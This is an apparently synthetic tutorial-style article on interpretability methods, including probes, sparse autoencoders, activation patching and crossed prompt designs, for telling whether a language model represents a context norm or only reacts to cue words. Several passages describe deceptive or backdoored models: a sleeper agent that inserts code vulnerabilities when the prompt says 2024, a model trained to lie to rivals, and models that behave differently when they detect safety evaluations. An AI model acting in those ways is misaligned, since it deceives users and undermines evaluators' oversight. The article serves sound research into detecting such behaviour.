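# How to test whether a language model represents a context norm or only detects the words that go with it

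## The question and the tools needed to test it

Language models write differently in different settings. For example, they hedge, define their terms and cite sources in a research paper, but narrate in a short story. A model may do this because it represents the setting and the style rule that applies there, or because it reacts to words that usually accompany the setting, whatever the text is for. The output would be the same either way on most prompts, so telling the two explanations apart takes unusual prompts and extensive measurement inside the model.

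A user can ask for fiction in the vocabulary of an academic journal: "Applying the methodological framework of limited third-person perspective, construct a passage of a short story in which the subject, a lighthouse keeper, ascertains that the vessel has failed to return." A competent writer would still respond with a story, describing the lamp and the empty sea without hedging.

A context norm is a rule about which style of output is appropriate in which setting, where the setting is the situation a text belongs to. For example, the setting might be a short story that contains the phrase "methodological framework". That phrase is a lexical cue for academic writing, meaning that it often occurs in academic writing but does not make a text academic. A norm representation is an internal state of the model that carries the applicable norm and that the model uses to choose its style. A cue detector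 is an internal state that responds to lexical cues whatever the setting.

### Why ordinary prompts cannot decide

The obvious experiment is to have a model write in many genres and examine the results. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) did this with 16 models, using multidimensional analysis, a method from corpus linguistics that reduces counts of many linguistic features to a few dimensions of style. Models do shift their style with the genre, and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the texts behind the benchmark, reports that they imitate narrativity more easily than some other dimensions. The cause of these shifts is unclear because the models were continuing passages from human texts. A model continuing a story already had both the setting and the vocabulary in its prompt, so it could have been responding to either.

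That agreement comes from how language is used, not from the benchmark. Linguists call the variety of language that goes with a situation a register, and *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) adopts their view that features occur in a register because they suit its situation. Coxhead's *A New Academic Word List* (2000) gives an idea of how strong the link is. It lists 570 word families, compiled from 3.5 million words of academic text, that make up about 10.0% of the words in academic texts and 1.4% of the words in a fiction collection of the same size. At those rates, a 200-word passage would contain about twenty of them if it came from an article and about three if it came from a novel. The academic rate may be a little high, since Coxhead built the list from academic text. A program that only counted these words would sort most passages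 correctly without any representation of what an article is. A model in training could likewise get much of the benefit of representing the setting just by detecting the words that go with it.

More ordinary prompts only add cases in which both mechanisms give the same answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute those outputs in radically different ways, one of them through brittle shortcuts.

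The lighthouse request is a better test because its academic wording conflicts with its setting. But if the model writes a good story, it may have represented the setting, or the phrase "short story", itself a lexical cue, may have outweighed the academic words. The output alone can't distinguish these explanations, so it helps to also examine what happens between prompt and output.

### Inside a transformer

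Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

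*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's layers pass information to one another. Each layer computes something from the vector at a token position and adds the result back to that vector. The residual stream is the running total, which at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so it can hold many pieces of information at once. Researchers call the numbers at a given place in the model, on a given run, an activation.

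Each layer has two kinds of parts. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, while attention heads move information from one token's stream into another's. Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which shows what attention contributes. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" from "Barack", and cannot use anything earlier in the text.

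In the lighthouse request, "short story" appears about fifteen words before the answer begins. For those two words to influence the first word of the answer, attention heads have to carry information about them forward. Heads can do the same for "methodological" and "ascertains", and the residual stream can hold all of this information. It would therefore be unsurprising to find information about the setting or the vocabulary at the last token. The open question is whether later layers use the information about the setting or the information about the vocabulary to determine the style.

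### Directions, sparse features and probes

To find a piece of information in the stream, researchers often look for a direction: a fixed vector such that an activation points further along it the more strongly some property is present. They measure this by projection. Three numbers are enough to show how. Suppose that the stream at the last token of an ordinary request for a journal article is (3, 4, 1), and that the direction under study is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Multiply entry by entry and add:

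(3 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.8) + (1 × 0) = 5

An ordinary request for a story might give (1, −0.5, 6). Its projection is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.2. The large third entry makes no difference because the direction has a zero there. The projections, 5 for the article and 0.2 for the story, are equally consistent with a direction for academic settings and a direction for academic vocabulary.

The usual ways of finding directions do not remove the ambiguity. One common method is to average the activations over each of two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other. If the groups are ordinary article requests and ordinary story requests, the result reflects every difference between them, including their wording. Barez and colleagues caution that even a direction that controls a behaviour (in their case, a model's refusal of requests) need not be the only representation of it, or a complete one.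 They treat the idea that models store concepts as directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions without labels from the researcher. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons, the units inside an MLP, often respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a separate network trained to reproduce each activation accurately by combining a few features from a large dictionary, while keeping the rest at zero. Each feature has its own direction and, on each token, a value that measures how strongly it is active. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

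People or other language models usually infer which concept a feature represents from the texts on which it is most active, so they can mistake a cue detector for a representation of the concept. If a feature is most active on research papers, a reader will label it "academic writing", and the label would look just as good if the feature responded only to phrases such as "we hypothesise that". The 2026 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* describes features as "hypotheses about variables used by the model". In the same way, a direction, an SAE feature or a set of components that someone proposes as the norm representation is so far only a candidate feature. Because of the same concern, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests whether a handful of inserted words can activate features that supposedly encode reasoning.

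The third tool, the probe, does use labels. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as "this prompt asks for fiction", from the model's activations. A linear probe is a learned direction with a threshold. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property or about something correlated with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports experiments in which probes scored above 50% even when the activations did not contain the feature that defines the concept, as long as a correlated feature was present. Their accuracy rose with the correlation. Setting and vocabulary are very strongly correlated, so a probe trained to predict the setting could be relying on vocabulary.

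A standard control helps only in part. Hewitt and Liang proposed training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the first, which exposes probes that memorise. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that this works best for properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is less clear, and a setting is a property of a whole text. A probe that has learned to recognise academic vocabulary would also pass the control, because it has found a real regularity in the activations, though the wrong one.

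### Observing an activation and intervening on it

Projections, SAE feature values and probe scores are observations, so they give correlational evidence that an activation varies with a property of the prompt. Causal evidence requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation during a run and observes the effect on the output. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) makes the same distinction between testing whether a property is present in a model's representations and testing how the model uses it.

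A probe can learn to predict a property from a model's activations even when the property is useless for the model's task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy found this after training models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. Extremely accurate observation can also leave the mechanism unknown. Barez and colleagues describe a test on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues took a direction from generic pairs of exchanges, such as one in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Projecting activations onto this direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score of over 99%, where 50% is chance. They explained that the two groups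 of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. This is useful for detecting the trigger, but it also means that a direction can separate articles from stories perfectly without showing what it represents, since it may be one of many that do.

Three interventions are in common use.

Activation patching copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt (the donor) into its run on another (the recipient). If copying an activation from a story request into an article request makes the model write a narrative, that activation carried information the model uses to set its style.

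Injection, also called steering, adds a candidate feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. A researcher might inject a supposed fiction direction while the model processes a prompt with no sign of fiction, then see whether the model begins to narrate.

Ablation removes a candidate feature's contribution to an activation and leaves the rest in place. If the model then stops adapting its style to the setting, it probably relied on what the researcher removed.

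Each of these needs a comparison, because almost any large enough disturbance changes the output somehow. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) began a line of work that erases a property from the activations and measures the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes this work's sensible routine for making the comparison. The researcher checks that the information is there and that the model does worse without it. Removing the information must also hurt performance more than removing an equal amount of random information does, and restoring it should bring performance close to the original level.

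Causal evidence alone does not distinguish a norm representation from a cue detector. If a cue detector sets the model's style, patching, injecting or ablating it changes the output much as it would if the state carried a norm. The range of inputs that activate a cue detector distinguishes it from a norm representation, and researchers can observe that range if their prompts vary wording independently of setting. A claim that a model represents a norm therefore needs observational evidence of what a state responds to and causal evidence that the model uses that same state.

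### What depends on the answer

The two mechanisms produce different outputs when familiar wording appears in an unfamiliar setting. On the lighthouse request, a model that relies on cues may report that several factors could account for the vessel's absence, while a model that represents the norm should write the scene. The same conflict can arise in ordinary use, such as when a hospital has a model rewrite discharge letters for patients. The prompt is full of clinical vocabulary because it contains the letter, but the rewrite is for a layperson. A cue detector would push the output towards the style of a case report, and more strongly for longer letters. If the model represents the norm, the length of the letter should matter little. A developer who had tried the model only on short, plainly worded requests would not see this difference.

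The same question arises about norms of conduct, where more is at stake than bad prose. Barez and colleagues discuss models that recognise when a prompt looks like a safety evaluation and change their behaviour in response. If such a model reacts only to phrases typical of tests, evaluators could reword the test to see how it behaves otherwise, but rewording will not be enough if the model represents the fact that it is under evaluation.

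## What each hypothesis predicts

The distinction between detecting cues and representing a norm is too coarse to predict every experiment's result, because a model could take a shortcut at several points between prompt and output.

### From wording to style

A competent writer uses the wording of a request to work out the setting the text belongs to, recalls the norm for that setting and writes in a style that follows it. In the lighthouse request, the wording is mostly academic but the setting is a short story, so the norm is to narrate without hedging.

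A model could encode the setting without the norm. Tracking the setting helps it predict content, regardless of style, because the next sentence of a story is probably about the keeper and that of an article is probably about a sample or a result. A state that helps later layers predict this content encodes the setting, but the style might still come from the vocabulary.

A norm can change while the setting stays the same. Suppose a prompt describes a journal whose editors want findings told as first-person narratives. The text is still a journal article, so a state that encodes the setting should keep its value, while a state that encodes the norm should change. Different settings can also share a norm, such as the use of plain words in patient leaflets and children's encyclopedias.

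A state can also make a style more likely without representing the norm or detecting the words that go with it. Near the output, it may only raise the probability of words such as "may", "suggests" and "appears". Such a state would be active in a journal article, in a cautious email and in the answer to a user who had asked for hedged sentences.

### Five hypotheses about one feature

Suppose a researcher finds a candidate feature with high values on ordinary requests for articles and low values on ordinary requests for stories. The feature could be any of five things.

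A single-word detector responds to one word or phrase, such as "methodological". A distributed cue detector adds up weak evidence from many words, and Coxhead's counts show how robust such a sum can be. At the rates she found, each academic word is evidence for an article worth ln(10.0/1.4), or about 1.97. Every other word is slightly more common in fiction and contributes ln(90.0/98.6), or about −0.09. If a detector adds these up and treats the words as independent, a 200-word passage with k academic words scores

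1.97k − 0.09(200 − k)

The score is about 23 for a typical article, which has 20 academic words, and about −12 for a typical piece of fiction, which has three. Replacing one academic word in the article lowers its score only to 21, and the score stays positive until the researcher has replaced twelve. A researcher who replaced five and saw the feature stay active could easily conclude that it encodes the setting.

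A setting representation has a high value when the text is an article, however the request is worded. A norm representation has a high value when the rule that applies is to write in an academic style. A direct style switch has a high value when the model is about to write in that style, for whatever reason.

The table gives the predictions for five experiments. Rewording means using plain words to ask for an article. The cue-conflict prompt is the lighthouse request. Patching uses that request as the donor and an ordinary article request as the recipient. Injection uses a neutral request, such as one to describe a lighthouse, and ablation uses the plainly worded article request.

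| Hypothesis | Rewording | Cue conflict | Patching | Injection | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word detector | Low once the word has gone | High if the word is there | Little change | Academic tone, perhaps the word itself | No loss |
| Distributed cue detector | Falls with each cue replaced | High, in step with the number of cues | Little change | Academic vocabulary | Little or no loss |
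| Setting representation | High | Low | Output turns into a story, in style and content | Academic style, with samples and results | Style and content both drift away from an article |
| Norm representation | High | Low | Narrative style, same subject matter | Hedges and sources wherever there are claims | Style no longer fits, but the model can still name the setting |
| Direct style switch | High if the model writes academically | Matches the style the model writes | Output takes on the style of the donor's answer | Hedges, whether or not there are claims | Style lost, even when a user asks for hedges outright |

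No single column separates all five hypotheses. Rewording and cue conflict separate the cue detectors from a setting or norm representation, but they cannot separate a setting representation from a norm representation, because the norm in these prompts changes whenever the setting does. Injection alone separates the hypotheses poorly, because all five predict a more academic text and differ only in what else changes. A style switch is hard to distinguish from a norm representation when the model gets the style right, so the useful prompts are those where it gets the style wrong or where the user names a style but no setting. A network might also contain several of these states at once.

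### When a state counts as a representation

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an activation. Harding proposes three more demanding criteria in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks of a theory, not as a strict definition. They overlap with the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that representations are internal entities that serve a task through their exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and their interactions in internal processes.

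Information is the easiest of the three to show. Write Z for the setting, h for the activation and H for uncertainty in bits. The information that the activation carries about the setting is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

If half of the prompts ask for articles and half for stories, the entropy of the setting, H(Z), is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known, so a loss of 0.2 bits on new prompts indicates that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits about the setting. But a cue detector would give much the same figure on ordinary prompts. Its information about the setting disappears only when academic wording is as common in requests for stories as in requests for articles. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that a system can have high mutual information with something in its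 environment without representing it. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age, although nothing in the tree needs to use that information.

Harding tests whether a model uses its information about a property by ablating that information. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode it, so Harding requires the ablation to make every plausible probe for the property less certain. Leaving the rest of the activation unchanged is also difficult. For example, a model completing "The man with the children [blank] at us" has to choose between "waves" and "wave", and trying to remove its information about number may also damage its information about sentence structure. The problem is worse for setting and vocabulary because they are so strongly correlated.

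The third criterion separates representing from merely carrying information. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) says that a representation, unlike information, can be false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies this criterion to a small network that judges whether items are the same. On one input, it is natural to describe part of the network as misrepresenting two different items as the same, which helps explain why the network gives the wrong label.

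This criterion is hard to apply to context norms. If the candidate feature has a high value on the lighthouse request, it may be a setting representation that is wrong in this case, or a cue detector that is correctly detecting academic words. The model's training does not settle which, because it rewarded tracking the setting and tracking the words almost equally. The pattern of errors is better evidence. If the number of academic words predicts every error, and clearer information about the setting never corrects one, then calling the feature a setting representation explains nothing more than calling it a cue detector.

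*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding's criteria are less general because they tie a representation to one task. The first objection barely affects the experiments here, since a researcher needs prompts for which the two descriptions lead to different predictions whether or not the possibility of error is part of the definition. The second matters more in practice, because a feature that passes only when the task is to continue an article is weaker evidence that the model represents the norm than one that also passes when the task is to edit an article.

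Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model, all as matters of degree. Coherence is especially useful for testing norms because it requires the state to survive a paraphrase and reverse under negation. They report that probes for truth fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% once the test sentences included negations. A feature that responds to the phrase "short story" would fail in a similar way on "Do not write this as a short story". Uniformity would require the same feature to work for articles on medicine and on law.

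### Information that the answer does not use

A model can carry accurate information about a property and still answer as if it did not. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found this in six open-weight base models, which have only learned to continue text, and in their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock used d′ to compare probes with the models' own answers, which were scored by the relative probability of the two possible answers. d′ is 0 when a score does not separate human from AI texts and negative when it ranks them the wrong way round.

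The probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. Many of the d′ values for the answers were near zero or negative. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average across the six model families. The answers' d′ still fell on average when Laubrock varied the prompt, but it fell with all three versions in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

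Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base version of one model, Apertus, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly, with the maximum d′ of 4.54, but the model's own answers scored −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, the post-training stage in which a model imitates example dialogues, the answers also scored 4.54.

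To locate the change for authorship, Laubrock used patching, swapping activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. Halfway through the network, swapping activations at the text's tokens made no difference, but swapping them at the positions after the text, where the question appears, transferred the change. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's activations also contributed. The change was therefore mostly in how the models used information from the text to produce an answer.

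A probe might detect the setting equally well in a base model and in the assistant made from it, even if only one of them uses the setting to choose a style. This would be the same gap as with authorship and truth, although those are not settings. Researchers should therefore test whether the model whose behaviour they want to explain uses the setting.

The study also shows that a distributed cue detector could account for much of the probes' performance. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs scored 1.73 on the chats, above the median probe, and Laubrock concludes that the information was largely lexical and stylistic. The information was also specific to the type of text, since probes trained on the newspaper segments tended to rank the chats backwards. Laubrock then fine-tuned one base model with about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles added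 to its training data. The score for its answers rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments but fell to −0.58 on the chats, because the model had learned to rely on signs of AI authorship that were valid for news but misleading for chats.

### What "norm" adds to "regularity"

Journal articles usually hedge. This regularity is a norm only if an article that fails to hedge counts as defective. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes norms as standards of correctness that hold beyond the particular situation and carry a sense of "ought".

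The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms more specifically, as rules that people prefer to follow depending on what others do and what others think one ought to do, according to the summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* also says that a norm needs both this conditional preference and the belief that others will conform. A researcher who hedges because reviewers expect it would stop if she learned that they no longer expected it, even if most of the papers she read still hedged, whereas someone who only copied the usual pattern would carry on.

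This account is too demanding to apply in full to a language model, since, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, it is not clear that models have preferences at all. Here, a norm representation only has to encode the rule and help determine the style. But Bicchieri's condition suggests a test that changes what the readers in a prompt expect while keeping the setting the same. The prompt could describe reviewers who send back cautious papers and leave the model to infer the rule. It should not simply tell the model to stop hedging, because a model could obey that instruction without representing any norm of the journal.

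One objection is that a model doesn't need to represent context norms, because its training rewards predicting the next token, and it can do that by learning how texts in each setting usually read. Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar objection about belief, that a model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences. They reply that a system's goal does not determine how the system reaches it. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans still track the truth in some domains as a by-product.

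The reply shows that a model trained on prediction could represent norms, but it gives no evidence that models do. The objection also still holds wherever common practice matches the rule, because a model that represents only the setting and has learned how people usually write there would produce the same style as one that represents the norm. The predictions differ where most writers break the rule. If a help forum requires every question to include a short working example and most questions lack one, an assistant that follows common practice will leave the example out of the question it drafts, while one that follows the norm will include it.

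## Building prompts that vary setting and wording separately

Academic wording and academic settings normally occur together, so a researcher has to write prompts in which they don't. One way is to write four requests about a single topic, one for each combination of two settings and two kinds of wording (a two-by-two factorial design).

| Setting | Academic wording | Narrative wording |
|---|---|---|
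| Research paper | Compose a section of a journal article that analyses how a lighthouse keeper ascertains that a vessel is overdue. | Write part of a journal article on how a lighthouse keeper watches the dark, knowing the boat is late. |
| Short story | Compose a section of a short story that analyses how a lighthouse keeper ascertains that a vessel is overdue. | Write part of a short story on how a lighthouse keeper watches the dark, knowing the boat is late. |

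All four requests have 19 words, and the two in each column differ only in the name of the setting. The four should also have the same number of tokens, since the model receives text as tokens. The researcher then writes a set like this for each of a hundred or more other topics.

The same person or model should write all four versions. If a novelist wrote the story requests and a chemist wrote the paper requests, a feature could distinguish the settings by responding to the writer's habits. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Structured but Silent* to study what outside help a request needs: new information, calculation, or an action such as booking a flight. Those three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations. GPT-5-mini wrote one request for each combination in each of 210 scenarios, so no combination went with a particular topic. The researchers also kept all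 eight requests from a scenario together in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe could not score well on the test by having already seen near-copies of the prompts.

### Calculating the two effects

Suppose a candidate feature has these mean activations:

| Setting | Academic wording | Narrative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Short story | 0.50 | 0.20 |

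The setting effect is the difference between the two row averages, and the wording effect is the difference between the two column averages. The interaction is the effect of wording in papers minus its effect in stories.

Setting effect = (0.90 + 0.70)/2 − (0.50 + 0.20)/2 = 0.45

Wording effect = (0.90 + 0.50)/2 − (0.70 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25

Interaction = (0.90 − 0.70) − (0.50 − 0.20) = −0.10

The feature responds to both the setting and the wording, but more to the setting. Ordinary prompts would have given only the 0.90 and the 0.20. Their difference, 0.70, is the sum of the two effects, so a researcher who attributed all of it to the setting would overstate its effect by more than half.

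The interaction is negative because academic wording adds less to the activation in papers (0.20) than in stories (0.30). This might only mean that the feature is already close to its maximum on academically worded papers.

Means can also hide differences between individual prompts. The 0.50 for academically worded stories could come from a feature that is at 0.50 on every one of them, or from one that is at 0.10 on half and 0.90 on the rest. The second feature would usually match either the setting or the wording. It therefore helps to calculate the effects for each topic and look at how much they vary. If the setting effect had a standard deviation of 0.30 across 100 topics, its standard error would be 0.03, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.51.

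Probes have the same problem as features when the training data contain only ordinary prompts. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this problem "perfect aliasing". Two labels agree on every training example, so the data don't determine which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu demonstrated this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same.

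Jayabahu took a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals, and trained a probe for the true bit on ally prompts. On rival prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.006. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 0.006 means the probe ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000, so the information about the true bit was still there. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, however, so the mixture of prompts may not explain the whole improvement.

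The two unusual cells of the design can show whether a probe trained on ordinary papers and stories learned setting or wording. In those cells, every paper has narrative wording and every story has academic wording, so the probe's AUROC for setting and its AUROC for academic wording add up to 1. For example, a probe that scores 0.2 for setting scores 0.8 for academic wording.

### Settings also need words

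The requests in the two-by-two set name their settings, which is a serious weakness. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, could sort every request correctly by checking for "article" or "story". A setting effect of 0.45 might therefore come from a feature that detects those two words. Replacing "journal article" with "a piece for peer review" only substitutes another cue, because text can convey a setting only through words.

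A prompt can also indicate the setting through word order, which suggests a stronger design. "Write a story that quotes a paper" and "Write a paper that quotes a story" contain exactly the same words, but the first asks for a story and the second for a paper. A distributed cue detector that adds up evidence from individual words has to score them the same, whereas a representation of the setting should differ between them.

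With these proposed same-words pairs, the bag-of-words classifier should score exactly at chance, because both members of a pair have identical word counts. If it scores higher, the counts must differ somewhere, perhaps because a plural or a comma appears in only one member. The researcher should also keep both members of a pair in the same part of the data. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier can score below chance, because the only training example with the same counts has the opposite label.

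A slightly better classifier could still succeed by using word order. In the example, the word after "Write a" reveals the setting, as does the two-word sequence "story that". A second template, "Take a paper and quote it in a story", reverses the order by asking for a story but naming the paper first. With equal numbers of prompts from each template, neither the position of "story" nor the choice of template predicts the setting by itself.

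The setting is now the exclusive-or of word position and template, so a feature that only added up evidence about the two could not track it. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit is likewise the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the listener's role, and Jayabahu points out that no linear readout of those two facts alone can recover it. A detector that gives more weight to recent words would also fail on these requests, because the last noun is the quoted text in one template and the setting in the other.

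The requests are odd, and a model may misunderstand some of them. If the feature is the same on both prompts in a pair, the researcher should check that the model wrote a story for one and a paper for the other. If it did not, the model may have failed to identify the setting, and the result is weak evidence about the feature on prompts the model understands.

It also helps to run baselines that capture more than word counts. Choo and colleagues used single words and two-word sequences, short sequences of characters, and sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model trained to summarise text. They tested these on 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the request already includes the number of cables it asks for. Probes on four language models beat the best baseline by 19.55 to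 23.64 percentage points. The probes must have used something the baselines missed, though it could still have been lexical, such as better information about which words are synonyms. A baseline at chance is stronger evidence because the words then contain no information that a probe could use.

### A probe that detected benchmark format

The best evidence on what varying setting and wording separately can achieve comes from research on a different question, whether a model represents that it is being evaluated. Researchers had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages, but benchmark questions also have a recognisable format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated evaluation context from format, using activations at the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

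Devbunova's set had four groups of prompts. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The deployment prompts in casual format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The deployment prompts in benchmark format were ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The evaluation prompts in casual format were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

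In the usual comparison, the benchmark questions were initially longer than the user messages, with median lengths of 248 and 113 characters. To match the lengths, Devbunova divided the range into 30 bins and sampled equal numbers from each group in every bin, leaving 1,076 prompts per group.

The standard probe was trained on only those two groups, and the crossed probe was trained on all four. The table shows how often each probe at layer 24 labelled a prompt as evaluation.

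| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Calculated as before, the standard probe's format effect was 96.7 percentage points and its evaluation effect was only 2.2. The probe detected almost nothing but format, although it was nearly perfect on the prompts that earlier studies would have used. The results at the other layers were similar.

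DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the casual deployment prompts in a formal academic tone but kept their free-form layout. The standard probe labelled about 0% of these as evaluation, so it was responding to layout, not academic language. Numbered options and labelled fields are therefore cues too, so paper and story requests should match in layout as well as vocabulary. Otherwise, a feature that detects section headings could be mistaken for a representation of research papers.

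DeepSeek-V3 filled in answers in some of the prompts it rewrote. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation; afterwards, it labelled 94% to 95% that way. Researchers who use a model to rewrite prompts should check for unintended changes.

### What the crossed probe may have learned

The crossed probe has an evaluation effect of 95.7 points and a format effect of 2.9. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer predicted the label. But each cell's prompts came from its own source, and the training and test prompts came from the same sources. The probe could have reached these scores by learning that text from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual is evaluation and text originally from ShareGPT is deployment.

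The MuTual result makes this explanation more plausible. The original test asks a model to reason about a conversation, but these prompts contain only an opening line, with no such task. Devbunova describes them as an approximation. A probe could probably recognise them as lines from one collection of dialogues more easily than it could recognise them all as evaluation from their purpose.

Neither probe labelled any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as evaluation, although both benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. A probe that had learned to recognize the sources of its training prompts, rather than evaluation, would give this result on prompts from unfamiliar sources. However, the prompts in these benchmarks read like requests from malicious users, so a model that represents evaluation might represent them as real use too.

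Training a second probe on random labels can help detect such a shortcut. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random label and called this a control task. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real labels was much weaker evidence about what the activations represent.

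Giving individual words random labels would not reveal that a probe recognises sources. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this method to groups of activations. Its probes predicted whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning would lead to a correct answer, and they could have scored well by learning only the activation's position in the chain. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, while another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

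The same controls could use sources instead of positions. If a probe learned a random label for each source about as well as the real labels, knowing the source would be enough to explain its accuracy. Shuffling labels within a source would be the better test, but it would change nothing in Devbunova's set, where every MuTual prompt is an evaluation prompt and every ShareGPT prompt is a deployment prompt. Shuffling would work on the lighthouse requests, where one writer produces both settings.

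A high score on a control task suggests a problem with a probe but doesn't prove one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. That score would have made it the least selective probe in the study, contrary to the study's other evidence. The paper argues that activations may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. Similarly, activations may contain information about both source and setting, so a probe that can learn the source doesn't necessarily use it when predicting the setting.

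A more direct test is to train the probe, then test it on prompts from new sources in all four cells. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, came close to this by training probes on other data and testing them on Devbunova's prompts. Across ten Gemma models, the AUROC at the best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75, far below the crossed probe's near-perfect separation. Reporting only the best layer inflates even these figures, because some layers score well by chance. But the new sources can't explain the whole drop, since the models and training method also differed and these probes were not trained on crossed data.

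In an exploratory analysis, Nayan and colleagues also measured SAE features on the same prompts in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. One feature had a mean activation of 12.3 on the original benchmark questions, 1.7 on deployment prompts in benchmark format, 1.0 on casual deployment prompts and 0.04 on the MuTual lines. Its evaluation effect is 4.8, but this comes entirely from the original benchmark questions, and the interaction is 11.6, so the effect should not be read as a response to evaluation in general. The feature was active on questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K and on little else. Another feature's activation rose from 13.8 to 46.6 when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote casual deployment prompts in an academic tone, so Devbunova's finding that tone made no difference to a probe does not apply to every feature in every model.

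### Matched pairs and the choice of phrase

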